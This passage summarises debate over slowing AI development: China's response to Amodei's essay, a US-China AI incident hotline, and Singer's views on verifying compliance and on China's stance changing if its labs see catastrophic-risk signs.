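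China's foreign ministry first responded to the calls for a slowdown by dismissing Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", as Singer recounts in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Later that month the US and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The hotline doesn't slow development, but it would let each side hear about accidents that might change its mind about slowing down.

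Any agreement to slow down would also need a way to check compliance, and Singer thinks the science of verification is too young for anyone to know what is technically possible. DeepSeek's published weights wouldn't help much, since they contain no information about the models it is still training.

Singer nevertheless thinks China's position could change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Companies that don't do red teaming will take longer to see these signs.
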